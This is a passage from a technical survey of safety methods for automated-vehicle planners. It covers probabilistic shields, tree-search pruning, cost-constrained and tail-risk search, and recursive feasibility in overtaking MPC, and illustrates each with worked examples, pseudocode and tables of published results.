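With a threshold of 0.995, the shield in the example permits the vehicle to pull out at every lorry. The value of 0.999 is the probability of avoiding a crash if the vehicle takes only the safest actions afterwards, which means never overtaking again. The shield uses the same calculation at the next lorry, so it permits pulling out again. After 1,000 such manoeuvres, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, although every action passed a check with a risk limit of 0.5%. Cano Córdoba shows that the risk of a whole run can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any per-step threshold below 1.

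For a journey of limited length, there is an upper bound. A permitted action lowers the highest attainable probability of staying safe by at most 1 − λ, and the safest action does not lower it at all. If at least one action passes at the start, the crash probability over n decisions is therefore at most

n (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9999 and one decision a second, the bound on the risk for an hour of driving is 3,600 × 0.0001 = 36%. To bring that bound down to 1 in 10,000, the designer would have to limit the risk of each decision to 1 in 36 million.

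A shield can instead track how much risk the vehicle may still take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a safety level to each state the vehicle reaches and proves that the resulting policy stays within the risk limit for the whole run. In the three-state example, a vehicle with a total risk allowance of 0.5% could overtake five times, at about 0.1% each, and would then have to wait behind every lorry.

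Any shield that guarantees a risk limit must sometimes overrule a planner that already meets it. Heck, Macák and colleagues proved this for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). In a driving version of their example, half of all journeys lead to junction A and half to junction B, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. Each junction offers one safe action and one unsafe action that always ends in a crash. A planner that takes the unsafe action at only one junction meets the limit, but a planner that takes it at both always crashes. When the vehicle reaches one junction, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done at the other. Permitting the unsafe action at both junctions would therefore let some planners exceed the limit, while forbidding it at either would overrule a planner that meets the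 limit.

Heck and colleagues build shields that permit as many actions as they safely can. The method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds decisions from a log of earlier runs, one at a time. It keeps an addition only if even the most dangerous planner that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the safety limit. Another version collects its log during use and updates the shield between runs. Updating after every step instead can break the guarantee, even though each shield is safe on its own.

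The table gives results for a simulated delivery drone in a model with 1,859 states. The drone's planner did not account for safety, and without a shield the drone crashed on 24% of runs, above the limit of 20%.

| Shield | Safe for the whole run? | Crash probability | Planner's choices permitted | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Yes | 0% | 21% | 2,700 |
| Limit on the added risk of each step | No | 24% | 100% | 2,600 |
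| Built from a log | Yes | 20% | 66% | 1,600 |
| Built during use | Yes | 16% | 54% | 700 |
| Built from a log, ignoring the history of the run | Yes | 5% | 24% | 1,200 |

The per-step shield blocked nothing, so the crash rate stayed above the limit. The shield built from a log permitted three times as many choices as the absolute one and used the full 20%. Most of this gain came from remembering what had happened earlier in the run. The per-step shield did better in a larger drone model. It happened to stay within the limit there and permitted 92% of the planner's choices, while the shield built from a log permitted 74%.

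All these shields were fast enough for a planner that decides once a second, and none needed more than 500 MB of additional memory. However, the tests used only small grid worlds and a power-management problem. The largest model had about 87,000 states, while Verbakel and colleagues' highway grid has about 10^17 states.

### Penalty and prohibition at a junction

Bouton and colleagues compared two trained planners, one with a crash penalty and one with a shield. The ego vehicle had to turn left while avoiding a pedestrian, a car or both. At each step, it could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². The other car followed right-of-way rules with random changes in acceleration, and the pedestrian walked at about 1 m/s with random variation. The shield used a threshold of 0.9999.

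They tested four policies. The rule-based policy resembled the one that controlled the other car. The penalty-trained policy was a deep Q-network with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for each action. A third policy chose at random among the actions the shield permitted. The fourth was a deep Q-network that learned to choose among the permitted actions. Each entry in the table gives the collision rate in 10,000 simulations and the average number of time steps to reach the goal.

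| Other road users | Rule-based | Penalty-trained | Shielded, random | Shielded, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.05%, 41.8 | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0%, 77.1 | 0%, 17.2 |
| One car | 2.18%, 26.6 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0%, 76.3 | 0%, 22.4 |
| A car and a pedestrian | 3.62%, 42.1 | 0.96%, 22.2 | 0%, 87.3 | 0%, 28.5 |

With both a car and a pedestrian, the penalty-trained policy crashed 96 times in 10,000 runs. The shielded, trained policy never crashed but took 28% longer to cross. It took 52% longer with only a car and was 24% faster with only a pedestrian. The random policy did not crash either, so the safety must have come from the shield. Training made the crossing about three times as fast.

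Bouton and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 5, but raising the penalty did not close the gap. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed at least as fast as the random shielded policy. With a penalty of 5, the car did not move, which is a known risk of training with large penalties.

This is more direct evidence for prohibition than the highway experiment of Verbakel and colleagues, which did not test a version without the filter. But the two trained policies differed in more than the shield. The shield's safety probabilities came from an explicit model of how other road users behaved, while the penalty-trained network had to learn about collisions by trial and error. A planner that searched the same traffic model with a large crash penalty might have done better than the network, but the experiment did not include one.

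Bouton and colleagues also state that the trained policy inherits the shield's 0.9999 safety guarantee, but a per-step threshold does not ensure this. With one car, the trained policy needed 22.4 decisions on average, so the bound on its crash probability is 0.22%, not 0.01%. Across the three scenes, the two shielded policies completed 60,000 runs without a collision, which suggests a much lower average risk in this simulator, below about 1 in 20,000.

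### Splitting a crowded scene into pairs

The table of safety probabilities grows quickly with the number of road users. Bouton and colleagues rounded positions to 2 m and vehicle speeds to 2 m/s, which gave 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. A table for the ego vehicle and one car has about 162,000 states. Adding the pedestrian increases this to 23 million, and then adding a second car increases it to 18.6 billion.

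Computing one permitted set for the car and another for the pedestrian avoided the large table in the scene with both. The ego vehicle could take only actions in both sets, and it braked hard if there were none. This method does not account for how the car and the pedestrian affect each other. For example, a car that stops for the pedestrian may give the ego vehicle time to turn.

In a follow-up study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) computed the full table of 23 million states for one car and one pedestrian. They split larger scenes into every possible pair of a car and a pedestrian, so three cars and two pedestrians make six pairs. For each action, the shield looks up the safety probability for every pair and uses the lowest. They also added an unseen car and an unseen pedestrian, so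 the planner always allowed for either appearing from a hidden area. Their program could handle seven cars and one pedestrian while making a decision every 0.1 s. To handle more, they suggested deciding less often or evaluating the pairs in parallel.

The split still leaves out interactions between cars. For example, one car may have to stop behind another, but the table treats each as if the other were not there. Bouton and colleagues warn that using the lowest value can make the planner too cautious in crowded scenes.

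Using the lowest probability can also make the planner too optimistic, because it does not add up the separate risks. Suppose an action carries an independent risk of 0.00009 from each of ten cars. Every pair passes a threshold of 0.9999, but the total risk is about 0.0009, nine times the limit. Each probability also assumes that the vehicle will later do whatever is best for that pair, even though one pair may require it to accelerate and another to brake.

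Cano Córdoba describes the same conflict for a self-parking car with a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian. The conflict never occurred in the experiments, because braking hard is usually safe at parking speeds. Braking hard is less likely to be safe on a motorway, where a faster car may be close behind.

The parking shield also improved comfort. Across 20 simulated arrangements of pedestrians, adding it to an automatic emergency brake reduced the share of time the brake was active from 19% to 8%. Average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 0.65 m/s³ with the shield alone, compared with 1.00 m/s³ with the emergency brake alone. The car kept about the same average distance from pedestrians in both cases. The results varied widely between runs.

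In the follow-up study, the hardest junction scenario had a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, noisy sensors and obstacles that blocked the view. The shielded policy crossed about as fast as one trained with penalties and was much safer. But the formal guarantee does not apply to this scenario, because the safety table assumes exact positions and speeds and the vehicle had only estimates from a group of neural networks.

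### A highway shield with a 20 m rule

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computed absolute shields for a simulated highway. The shields required the ego vehicle to stay at least 20 m from other vehicles, allowed no risk, and had no limit on the lookahead. They varied the number of lanes and whether the ego vehicle could change its speed, and ran the calculations on a laptop.

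| Lanes | Speed of the ego vehicle | Size of the shield's table | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed | 358 | 0.1 s |
| 2 | Variable | 3,553 | 0.7 s |
| 3 | Fixed | 8,355 | under 2.7 s |
| 3 | Variable | 232,216 | 50 s |

Allowing the vehicle to change speed made the table 10 times as large with two lanes and 28 times as large with three. In the largest version, the state also had to include the previous action, because the simulator used that action to determine the vehicle's next speed. The program computes the table once, before the vehicle drives, so even a 50 s computation is acceptable. The table's growth is a greater concern, because a real road has more vehicles and more possible speeds.

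A table of 232,216 entries is too long for an engineer to check by reading, so Rieder and colleagues sort the states into four classes. The shield permits all actions in a *safe* state and only some in a *critical* state. In a *dangerous* state, every action exceeds the risk limit, and an *unsafe* state already violates the requirement. A decision tree with 57 nodes assigns every state of the largest model to a class. Smaller trees, averaging about 45 nodes, show which actions the shield permits.

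In the running highway scene, a 20 m rule would forbid pulling out, because the faster car would be only 12 m behind after one second. When both cars drive at 25 m/s, however, the rule is much less strict than RSS, which requires a gap of 78 m. A shield can compensate for a short minimum gap by looking ahead, but only if its model includes the sudden braking that the longer gap is meant to cover.

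Rieder and colleagues observed a small number of crashes while training with the largest shield, even with no risk allowed. They attribute the crashes to the model not matching the simulator exactly. Real traffic is harder to model than a simulator whose rules the researchers can inspect.

### Learning the probabilities while driving

Brorholt and colleagues consider the case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their program counts transitions during training and estimates a range for each probability, which narrows with more data. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the upper value and forbids the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower value and permits it.

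A cautious shield can stop the learner from collecting this data, because it treats actions the learner has rarely tried as risky. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner take a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield permits it. This helped the learner find better routes in some tests, but it means the shield does not fully protect the vehicle during training.

The shield did not always keep the final policy below the chosen limit. In a test with two aircraft, where the limit was 5% at each decision, 8.3% of the final runs were unsafe. The shield often found no action that met the limit and used its fallback.

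The length of the lookahead can matter as much as the probabilities. In another test, the learner chose between a safe road and one that gave a higher reward but could end in an unsafe state, and then followed its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield permitted the riskier road, and 40.1% of journeys became unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the learner took the safe road and no journey became unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

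## Enforcing the rules at every node of the search tree

A planner that applies its safety rules only to the first decision can base that decision on later moves that the rules will forbid. Suppose it chooses between actions A and B, looks two steps ahead and does not discount. Both actions earn 2 immediately. A leads to a move worth 8, but the rules will forbid it, and the best permitted alternative is worth 1. B leads to a permitted move worth 4. The planner chooses A because it expects a total of 10, but it can then earn only 3, whereas B would have earned 6.

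| Where the planner applies the rules | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 | A | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Every node | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | B | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The decision maker of Verbakel and colleagues works as described in the first row. In the highway scene, A could be closing in on the lorry to pull out a second later, and B could be slowing down behind it. Replanning exposes the mistake after one second, when the vehicle is already close behind the lorry.

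Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, describe the same mismatch in several earlier tree searches with cost limits. Those searches apply the limit only from the root of the tree, although the robot will apply it again each time it replans. The plan therefore assumes future behavior that differs from what the robot will actually do.

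### Permitted now, forbidden later

Sometimes the rules permit an action that later leaves the vehicle with no permitted action. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s towards a stationary queue that blocks both lanes 60 m ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s² and decides once a second. The safety check forbids only actions that cause contact within the next second, so the vehicle may keep its speed. The table shows what happens if it does so for one second and then brakes as hard as it can.

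| Second | Action | Speed at the end | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep speed | 25 m/s | 35 m |
| 2 | Full braking | 17 m/s | 14 m |
| 3 | Full braking | 9 m/s | 1 m |
| 4 | Full braking | collision at 8 m/s | none |

The first three actions pass, but no action passes in the fourth second. If the vehicle had braked fully from the start, it would have stopped 21 m short of the queue.

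A search that applies the check at every node and looks four decisions ahead can find this dead end. Every action fails the check at the node reached after three seconds, so the search deletes the action that led there. This leaves the node above with no permitted actions, and the deletions continue up to the root, where they remove "keep speed" from the permitted set. A search three decisions deep would still permit it. Pruning the tree removes such actions online, for the states within reach and only as far ahead as the tree extends, whereas a shield removes them in advance for every state in its model.

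### The pruning algorithm

The following version is for Monte Carlo tree search when each action has a single outcome. N is the number of visits, "total" is the sum of their returns, and Q is the average return.

```
EXPAND(node)
  a ← an action not yet tried at node
  child ← the state that the model predicts after a
  if the safety check rejects a or child:
      delete a at node
      if node has no actions left: DELETE_ACTION_INTO(node)
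  else:
      add child, run a rollout, back up its return

DELETE_ACTION_INTO(node)
  if node is the root: return the fallback manoeuvre
  (p, a) ← the parent of node and the action leading to node
  n ← N(p, a);  S ← total(p, a)
  delete a at p, with everything below it
  N(p) ← N(p) − n
  x ← p
  while x is not the root:
      (q, b) ← the parent of x and the action leading to x
      S ← n · r(q, b) + γ · S
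      N(q, b) ← N(q, b) − n;  N(q) ← N(q) − n
      total(q, b) ← total(q, b) − S
      Q(q, b) ← total(q, b) / N(q, b)
      x ← q
  if p has no actions left: DELETE_ACTION_INTO(p)
```

The loop in the second function repairs the statistics when the search discovers a dead end only after visiting the branch several times. In the two-step example, suppose the search has tried A ten times and followed it eight times with the move worth 8. The average for A is then (8 × 10 + 2 × 3)/10 = 8.6. If the search now finds that this move leads to a dead end and subtracts the eight visits, A's average drops to 3, below B's 6. Without the repair, A would need nine more visits at 3 each before its average fell below 6.

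AO* doesn't need this bookkeeping, because it stores the best value instead of an average and can leave the deleted action out of its next update.

### When only some outcomes are unsafe

When outcomes are random, an action may lead to several states, only some of which are unsafe. The search has to delete the whole action, not just the unsafe states, because the planner can't choose which outcome occurs. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a state worth 10. If the search deleted only the crash state, the average over the remaining outcomes would be 10, and the action's value would not reflect the risk of a crash.

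A strict search deletes an action if any outcome the model allows is unsafe or is a dead end, and it treats a state as a dead end if no action remains there. AO* can do this exactly at the nodes it expands, because it lists every outcome. On the coarse grid of Verbakel and colleagues, though, one spurious overlap among 100 to 200 outcomes would make the search delete a harmless action. The designer would need to use a finer grid or tolerate a small probability of unsafe outcomes.

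If Monte Carlo tree search deletes an action at the first unsafe sample, the rule becomes stricter the longer the search runs, until only actions without any risk remain. An action with a 1% chance of an unsafe outcome has an 86% chance of surviving 15 samples, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. With Gaussian noise, a movement could end anywhere, so a long enough search would delete every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore assume that each movement can miss its target by only a limited distance.

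### Pruning when the robot is unsure where it is

Zhitnikov and Indelman built such a search for robots that have only a rough estimate of their own position. Each node holds a belief made up of 500 particles, each a possible state. A belief passes the safety check if at least a fraction δ of its particles are in the safe region, so δ = 1 requires every particle to be safe.

The search checks each new node twice. The first check tests the belief after the simulated movement but before the simulated sensor reading. This belief is the average of all the beliefs that the possible readings could produce, so the check also covers readings that the search has not sampled. If it fails, at least one reading leads to an unsafe belief. An individual reading can still lead to an unsafe belief when the first check passes, so the search checks the belief again after the reading. When either check fails,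 the search deletes the action and corrects the counts and values of the nodes above it.

The guarantee holds no matter when the search stops, but it covers only the tree built by then. Zhitnikov and Indelman also proved that the values in one version of the algorithm converge to the best values under the constraint if rewards are bounded and the search can sample actions close to the best one.

They compared the method with a search that leaves unsafe actions in the tree and penalizes them using a weight, called a multiplier, that it adjusts as it runs. That search stays within its limit only once it has converged.

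| Test | Searches through the tree per decision | Multiplier: collisions, average reward | Pruning: collisions, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a line between a cliff and a pit | 15 | 16 of 70 runs, −76 | 0 of 70 runs, −115 |
| Cleaning robot beside a forbidden area | 1,000 | 0 of 70 runs, −46,500 | 0 of 70 runs, −28,086 |

In the first test, the robot had to stop in an interval narrower than the uncertainty about its own position. The pruned search ruled out jumping straight there, which avoided all collisions but reduced the reward. Seventy runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 4%.

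In the second test, the robot with the multiplier moved as far from the forbidden area as it could and never reached the exit. This shows a problem with using penalties in a search that averages results over visits. Suppose a safe action leads to a node with one continuation worth 10 and another that carries a penalty of 1,000. If the search explores the bad continuation once in 20 visits, the average for the safe action is (19 × 10 − 1,000)/20 = −40.5, although the robot would never choose the bad continuation. Pruning removes that visit from the average.

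A strict threshold can also make the task impossible. In another test, a robot had to push a puck into a goal while keeping both away from the edges. The table gives the results of 20 runs per setting.

| Required share of safe particles | Check before the sensor reading? | Runs without a collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | No | 30% | 90% |
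| 1 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | No | 20% | 90% |

Without the first check, four out of five runs had a collision even at the strictest threshold, because the search had sampled too few readings to find the dangerous ones.

In a test with many small obstacles, the search once deleted every action, including standing still. Some particles had ended up inside obstacles, and standing still left them there, so the belief failed the safety check. Zhitnikov and Indelman solved this by discarding the unsafe particles before simulating the next movement, reasoning that a robot that is still working cannot have been inside an obstacle. An automated vehicle can have the same problem if an imprecise position estimate overlaps with a neighbouring car.

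Zhitnikov and Indelman reviewed two planners from 2023 that combine shields with online planning for partially observable problems, and they report that both still let forbidden actions influence the search. One of them, by Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, applies its shield outside the search. The robot obeys the shield, but the values it uses to choose an action can depend on later moves that the shield will block, as in the first row of the two-step example.

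### Deleting unsafe nodes in traffic

The outcome of an action in traffic depends partly on other drivers. In *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, Li, Trinh and colleagues (2022) modelled two vehicles on conflicting paths as players in a game. The layers of their search tree alternate between the ego vehicle and the other driver, who each choose one of six accelerations every half second. When the search expands a node, it removes that node if the path to it from the root includes a collision or a crossing of the road edge.

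In the paper's notation, the vehicles move only after both have chosen their actions. Read literally, this notation places a collision below the other driver's choice in the tree. Removing the collision node deletes that choice but keeps the ego vehicle's action, so the planner can choose an action that is safe only if the other driver brakes. The search would have to delete the ego vehicle's action whenever any plausible response leads to a collision to enforce the rule strictly. The published pseudocode also has no step for a node whose actions are all unsafe.

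The search enforces the hard rule only within the tree. Beyond it, an unsafe rollout scores zero, which lowers the branch's average but does not remove the branch. A deeper tree therefore enforces the rule further into the future. After 30,000 iterations, an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search had reached only six layers, or three decisions by each vehicle, which cover 1.5 s. Li and colleagues used predicted trajectories to direct the search towards likely behaviour, and their tree reached nine layers, a little over 2 s. They made these predictions by adding noise to recorded trajectories, so a real prediction model might help less. Their experiments used recorded roundabout traffic and measured rewards and visit counts, but not collision rates.

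In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured collisions in a simulated two-lane roundabout without traffic lights. Four automated vehicles entered at once, either alone or with four human-driven vehicles. At each node, the search calculates a risk score for every pair of vehicles from their distance, relative speed and predicted paths. It ends a branch if the score exceeds 0.8 for two automated vehicles or 0.6 if one of them has a human driver. The limit is lower with a human driver because people's actions are harder to predict.

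| Planner | Collisions, all vehicles automated | Collisions, half of them human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game, in which one vehicle commits first | 16% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium, in which each plan is the best reply to the others | 11% | 29% |
| Tree search without adaptive risk evaluation | 13% | 17% |
| Tree search with it, depth 3 | 4% | 5% |
| Tree search with it, depth 8 | 0% | 2% |

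The deeper search had fewer collisions at about the same average speed, 5.2 to 5.3 m/s. This fits the argument about dead ends, since a deeper tree can expose them earlier.

The pruning rule limits a risk score, but the score is a weighted sum, so the limit does not correspond to any particular probability of a collision. The rule also does not prevent collisions on its own. In a further experiment, Lin, Lan and colleagues changed only how the vehicles shared the reward. When each vehicle received an equal part instead of a part that reflected its contribution, collisions rose from 2% to 14%. In the junction study by Bouton and colleagues, by contrast, even a vehicle that chose at random among the permitted actions had no collisions.

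A more cautious model of other drivers did not always help either. Lin, Lan and colleagues modeled drivers in the outer lane with more uncertainty than those in the inner lane. When they used the same uncertainty for both lanes, the collision rate rose to 11%, which they attribute to hesitation and deadlock. There were no collisions when they modeled no uncertainty, but only because the simulated drivers exactly followed the model the planner used to predict them.

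### Limits on expected cost

The searches described so far forbid any node that fails a check. A constrained MDP instead limits the average cost, so it can accept some violations. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, enforced such a limit by pruning. Before the system goes into use, they train a *safety critic*, a group of neural networks that predicts the expected future cost of an action. During the search, C-MCTS deletes an action if

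cost on the path so far + γ^t × predicted future cost > limit

where t is the depth of the node. This is stricter than a limit on the overall average. Suppose the limit is 1, and half of all futures cost 0 while the other half cost 2. The average meets the limit, but C-MCTS would prune the expensive half as soon as the critic recognised it. If the limit is zero, the rule amounts to a ban, because costs cannot be negative.

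The critic can be trained on a more accurate model than the search uses. In one test, a robot crossed a grid where wind sometimes blew it off course. The planner's model left out the wind, but the critic learned from a simulator that included it, with the probability of wind set to 0.25 instead of the true 0.3. Parthasarathy and colleagues report no violations. A highway planner could likewise assume during search that other vehicles keep a constant speed, and prune branches using a critic trained on drivers who brake and change lanes.

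However, if the networks disagree too much about an action, C-MCTS by default discards their prediction and leaves the action in the tree. This is dangerous because the networks are most likely to disagree in unfamiliar situations, which therefore get the least protection. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a low tolerance for disagreement, the search discarded most predictions and exceeded the cost limit. With a tolerance five times as large, it stayed within the limit. For driving, it would be safer to delete actions on which the networks disagree too much, as long as a fallback manoeuvre is available.

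The main tests used a simulated rover that collects rocks and may make only a limited number of measurements. The baseline was CC-MCP, an earlier search method that adjusts a multiplier while it runs.

| Grid and number of rocks | CC-MCP: reward after 1,048,576 iterations | C-MCTS: reward | C-MCTS: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 | 1,024 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.0 | 1,024 |
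| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 | 1,024 |

C-MCTS earned more reward than an ordinary tree search with a fixed penalty and exceeded the cost limit less often, with about a thousandth of the iterations, even though the penalty had the theoretically best size. The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the critic, and the cost in these tests is a count of measurements, which is far easier to predict than a crash.

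### Limits on the worst outcomes

An average can hide a few very bad outcomes. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) instead limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. Suppose 5 of 100 equally likely futures end in a crash with a cost of 1, and the others cost nothing. The average cost is 0.05 over all 100 futures, but 0.5 over the worst ten.

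Even this limit permits some crashes. If a crash has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, limiting the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes to 0.2 allows a crash probability of up to 2%.

Their first algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, does not delete actions. It subtracts a price from each action's score:

score = Q + exploration bonus − λ × (estimated CVaR + margin − remaining budget)

The multiplier λ acts as an adaptive penalty, rising when the estimated risk exceeds the budget and falling when it does not. A second algorithm, W-MCTS, adds a further margin to the risk estimate. This margin also acts as an adaptive penalty, shrinking as the search visits a state more often.

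The safety guarantee holds with high probability once each node has had enough visits. For one cost limit, the number required is

N ≥ 4 ln(2/δ)/((1 − α)² ε²)

where 1 − α is the share of worst outcomes, δ here is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and ε is the accepted error in the risk. For the worst 10%, a failure probability of 5% and an error of 0.1, each node needs about 148,000 visits. If the designer accepts an error of 1, about 1,500 are enough, which is still far beyond the 50-node search by Essalmi and colleagues.

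Zhang and colleagues tested seven algorithms in four simulated driving tasks, with 30 runs each. The cost of a step was 1 for a crash and less for faults such as leaving the lane. The table gives the highway results for the five tree searches.

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost of the worst 10% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| C-MCTS | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
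| Risk-averse tree search | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| W-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The ranking was the same on the other three tasks. Two reinforcement learning methods did worse than all the tree searches. It is unclear which method the C-MCTS row represents, because Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety critic to the paper that introduced CC-MCP.

The results also do not show that any algorithm stayed within the cost limit. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 4, which is 0.2 times the 20-step horizon. If it applies to the total cost, a trip that ends in a crash can stay below it, since a crash adds only 1. If it means 0.2 per step, W-MCTS exceeded it in all four tasks, with values between 0.24 and 0.27. The cost also cannot be converted into a crash rate, because it combines crashes with lesser faults.

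### Computing time

Checking every node takes time, but deleting an action avoids simulating everything below it. If five of nine actions pass at every node, a tree three decisions deep contains 125 action sequences instead of 729. Pruning saves time overall if the checks take less time than the simulations they avoid. A TTC or RSS check needs only a few operations per nearby vehicle. Set-based prediction takes longer, but the areas that other vehicles could reach do not depend on the ego vehicle's action, so the planner can compute them once and use them at every node.

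The next table compares what each method enforces with the search effort involved.

| Method | Rule | When the rule holds | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No collision or road-edge crossing at any node | Throughout the tree, if the other driver cooperates | 30,000 iterations |
| Zhitnikov and Indelman | A minimum share of safe particles at every node | Whenever the search stops, for the outcomes sampled | 15 to 1,500 searches through the tree |
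| Lin, Lan and colleagues | Risk score below a limit at every node | Throughout the tree, if the predictions are right | 58 ms per decision |
| Parthasarathy and colleagues | Expected cost below a limit | If the critic predicts correctly | 256 to 1,024 iterations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average cost of the worst outcomes below a limit | With high probability, after enough visits | About 148,000 visits per node for an error of 0.1 |

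Planning for four automated vehicles took 58 ms in MATLAB, well within the 200 ms between decisions, and the compiled code in a vehicle is usually faster. Lin, Lan and colleagues estimate that pruning reduced the search by a factor of about 1.4 and that the same program could plan for six to eight vehicles in real time. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared iterations instead of run times because C-MCTS was written in Python and CC-MCP in C++. Each C-MCTS iteration also includes the critic's predictions.

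A search without pruning can also avoid collisions if it has enough time. The planner by Peridis and colleagues for roads without lanes relies on penalties alone, and the penalty for a collision is smaller the later it occurs in the simulated future. With 30 iterations per decision, its vehicles drove slightly faster and collided often. Once the planner also considered vehicles behind, collisions fell to zero at 500 iterations in all three traffic densities. In the lightest traffic, guidance from a neural network reduced the number of iterations needed to 100. A pruned search also has to find a violation before time runs out, but it can delete the action after finding just one.

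## Keeping a permitted action available at every step

A hard constraint can forbid every action, but the vehicle still has to do something. Besides relaxing the less important rules, designers have two main remedies. They can prove recursive feasibility, which means that a planner with a permitted plan now will have one at every later step. They can also store a fallback manoeuvre that the vehicle has already checked and can carry out whenever the planner finds nothing better.

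Both remedies address a weakness of receding-horizon planning. The constraints cover only the planned stretch, so a plan can satisfy them all and still end in a state with no safe way out, like the dead ends beyond a search tree. Massiani and colleagues note that the safety of MPC depends heavily on its *terminal constraint*, a condition on the last state of the plan. For example, a designer might require each plan to end at a standstill or at a safe following distance.

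### Overtaking with hard constraints

Wang and colleagues built a planner for overtaking on two-lane British roads, where the ego vehicle may have to use the oncoming lane. Their MDP has three states (lane following, waiting behind a slower vehicle, and overtaking) and five actions. *Initialise* starts an overtake, *recover* returns to the left lane after passing, *prepare* switches from following to waiting, *abandon* breaks off an overtake, and *maintain* keeps the present state.

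Each state fixes a lane and a speed. Lane following means cruising, at 26 m/s in the simulations. Waiting means driving more slowly, or stopping if the vehicle ahead is within a distance d_safe. Once a second, the planner chooses the next N = 7 actions by minimising

Σ γ^i J(s_i, a_i) + J_f(s_N), summed over i = 0 to N − 1

The cost J of each second is 0 for lane following, 2 for overtaking and 10 for waiting. The terminal cost J_f covers everything after the seventh second.

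The ellipse around each of the other vehicles and the time-to-collision threshold for lane following are hard constraints at every predicted step. The penalty for waiting is five times the penalty for overtaking, which biases the planner toward overtaking whenever the constraints allow it.

The terminal cost comes from a *baseline policy*, a set of simple rules for what the vehicle does after the planned seven seconds. The vehicle waits while oncoming traffic is close, overtakes when the lane is clear, and returns once it is d_safe ahead of the slower vehicle. If it waits for 4 s and overtakes for 3 s, the terminal cost is 4 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 46 without discounting. Wang and colleagues assume a finite number of other vehicles, so the wait always ends and the cost stays finite.

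### Carrying the old plan forward

The proof of recursive feasibility builds the next plan out of the present one:

1. At time k, the planner has actions a₀ to a₆, which satisfy the constraints and lead to state s₇.
2. The vehicle carries out a₀. If everything moves as predicted, it arrives in state s₁.
3. Actions a₁ to a₆ are left over. They cover the same moments as before, so they still satisfy the constraints.
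4. The new plan needs a seventh action. The baseline policy supplies one for s₇, and a separate lemma shows that this action also keeps the vehicle outside every ellipse.
5. At least one permitted plan therefore exists at time k + 1. The planner may find a cheaper one, and the argument starts again.

A vehicle that waited forever would also satisfy the constraints, so Wang and colleagues use the same shifted plan to show that it eventually gets past. Without discounting, the shifted plan's cost is the old plan's cost minus that of the first second. The lowest achievable cost therefore falls by at least 10 after each second of waiting and by at least 2 after each second of overtaking. Because it cannot fall below zero, the vehicle must eventually return to lane following. This argument fails with discounting because the cost of the remaining plan can rise. With γ = 0.9, overtaking for 1 s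 and then waiting for 5 s has a cost of 38.9, but one second later the remaining wait has a cost of 41.0.

The lemma in step 4 assumes that a plan ending behind another vehicle leaves a distance of at least d_safe, but the optimisation requires only that the plan stay outside the smaller ellipse. The planner can therefore accept a plan to which the lemma does not apply. A terminal constraint requiring a distance of at least d_safe from the vehicle ahead would fix this.

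The proof also assumes a simplified vehicle that reaches its new speed within one step. This vehicle can stop from 26 m/s in one second, over 26 m, whereas a real car braking at 8 m/s² needs 42 m. Wang and colleagues expect the path planner and the low-level controller to compensate for minor inaccuracies, but the 16 m difference is more than three car lengths.

### Five simulated overtakes

Wang and colleagues tested the planner in five scenarios, running each once for 8 to 20 s. The ego vehicle started at 26 m/s and had no collisions.

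| Scenario | Other traffic | Ego vehicle's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parked car ahead, no moving oncoming traffic | Pulls out at 1 s, returns at 4 s |
| 2 | Parked car ahead, two oncoming cars at 24 m/s | Brakes at 1 s and stops, pulls out at 4 s, returns at 6 s |
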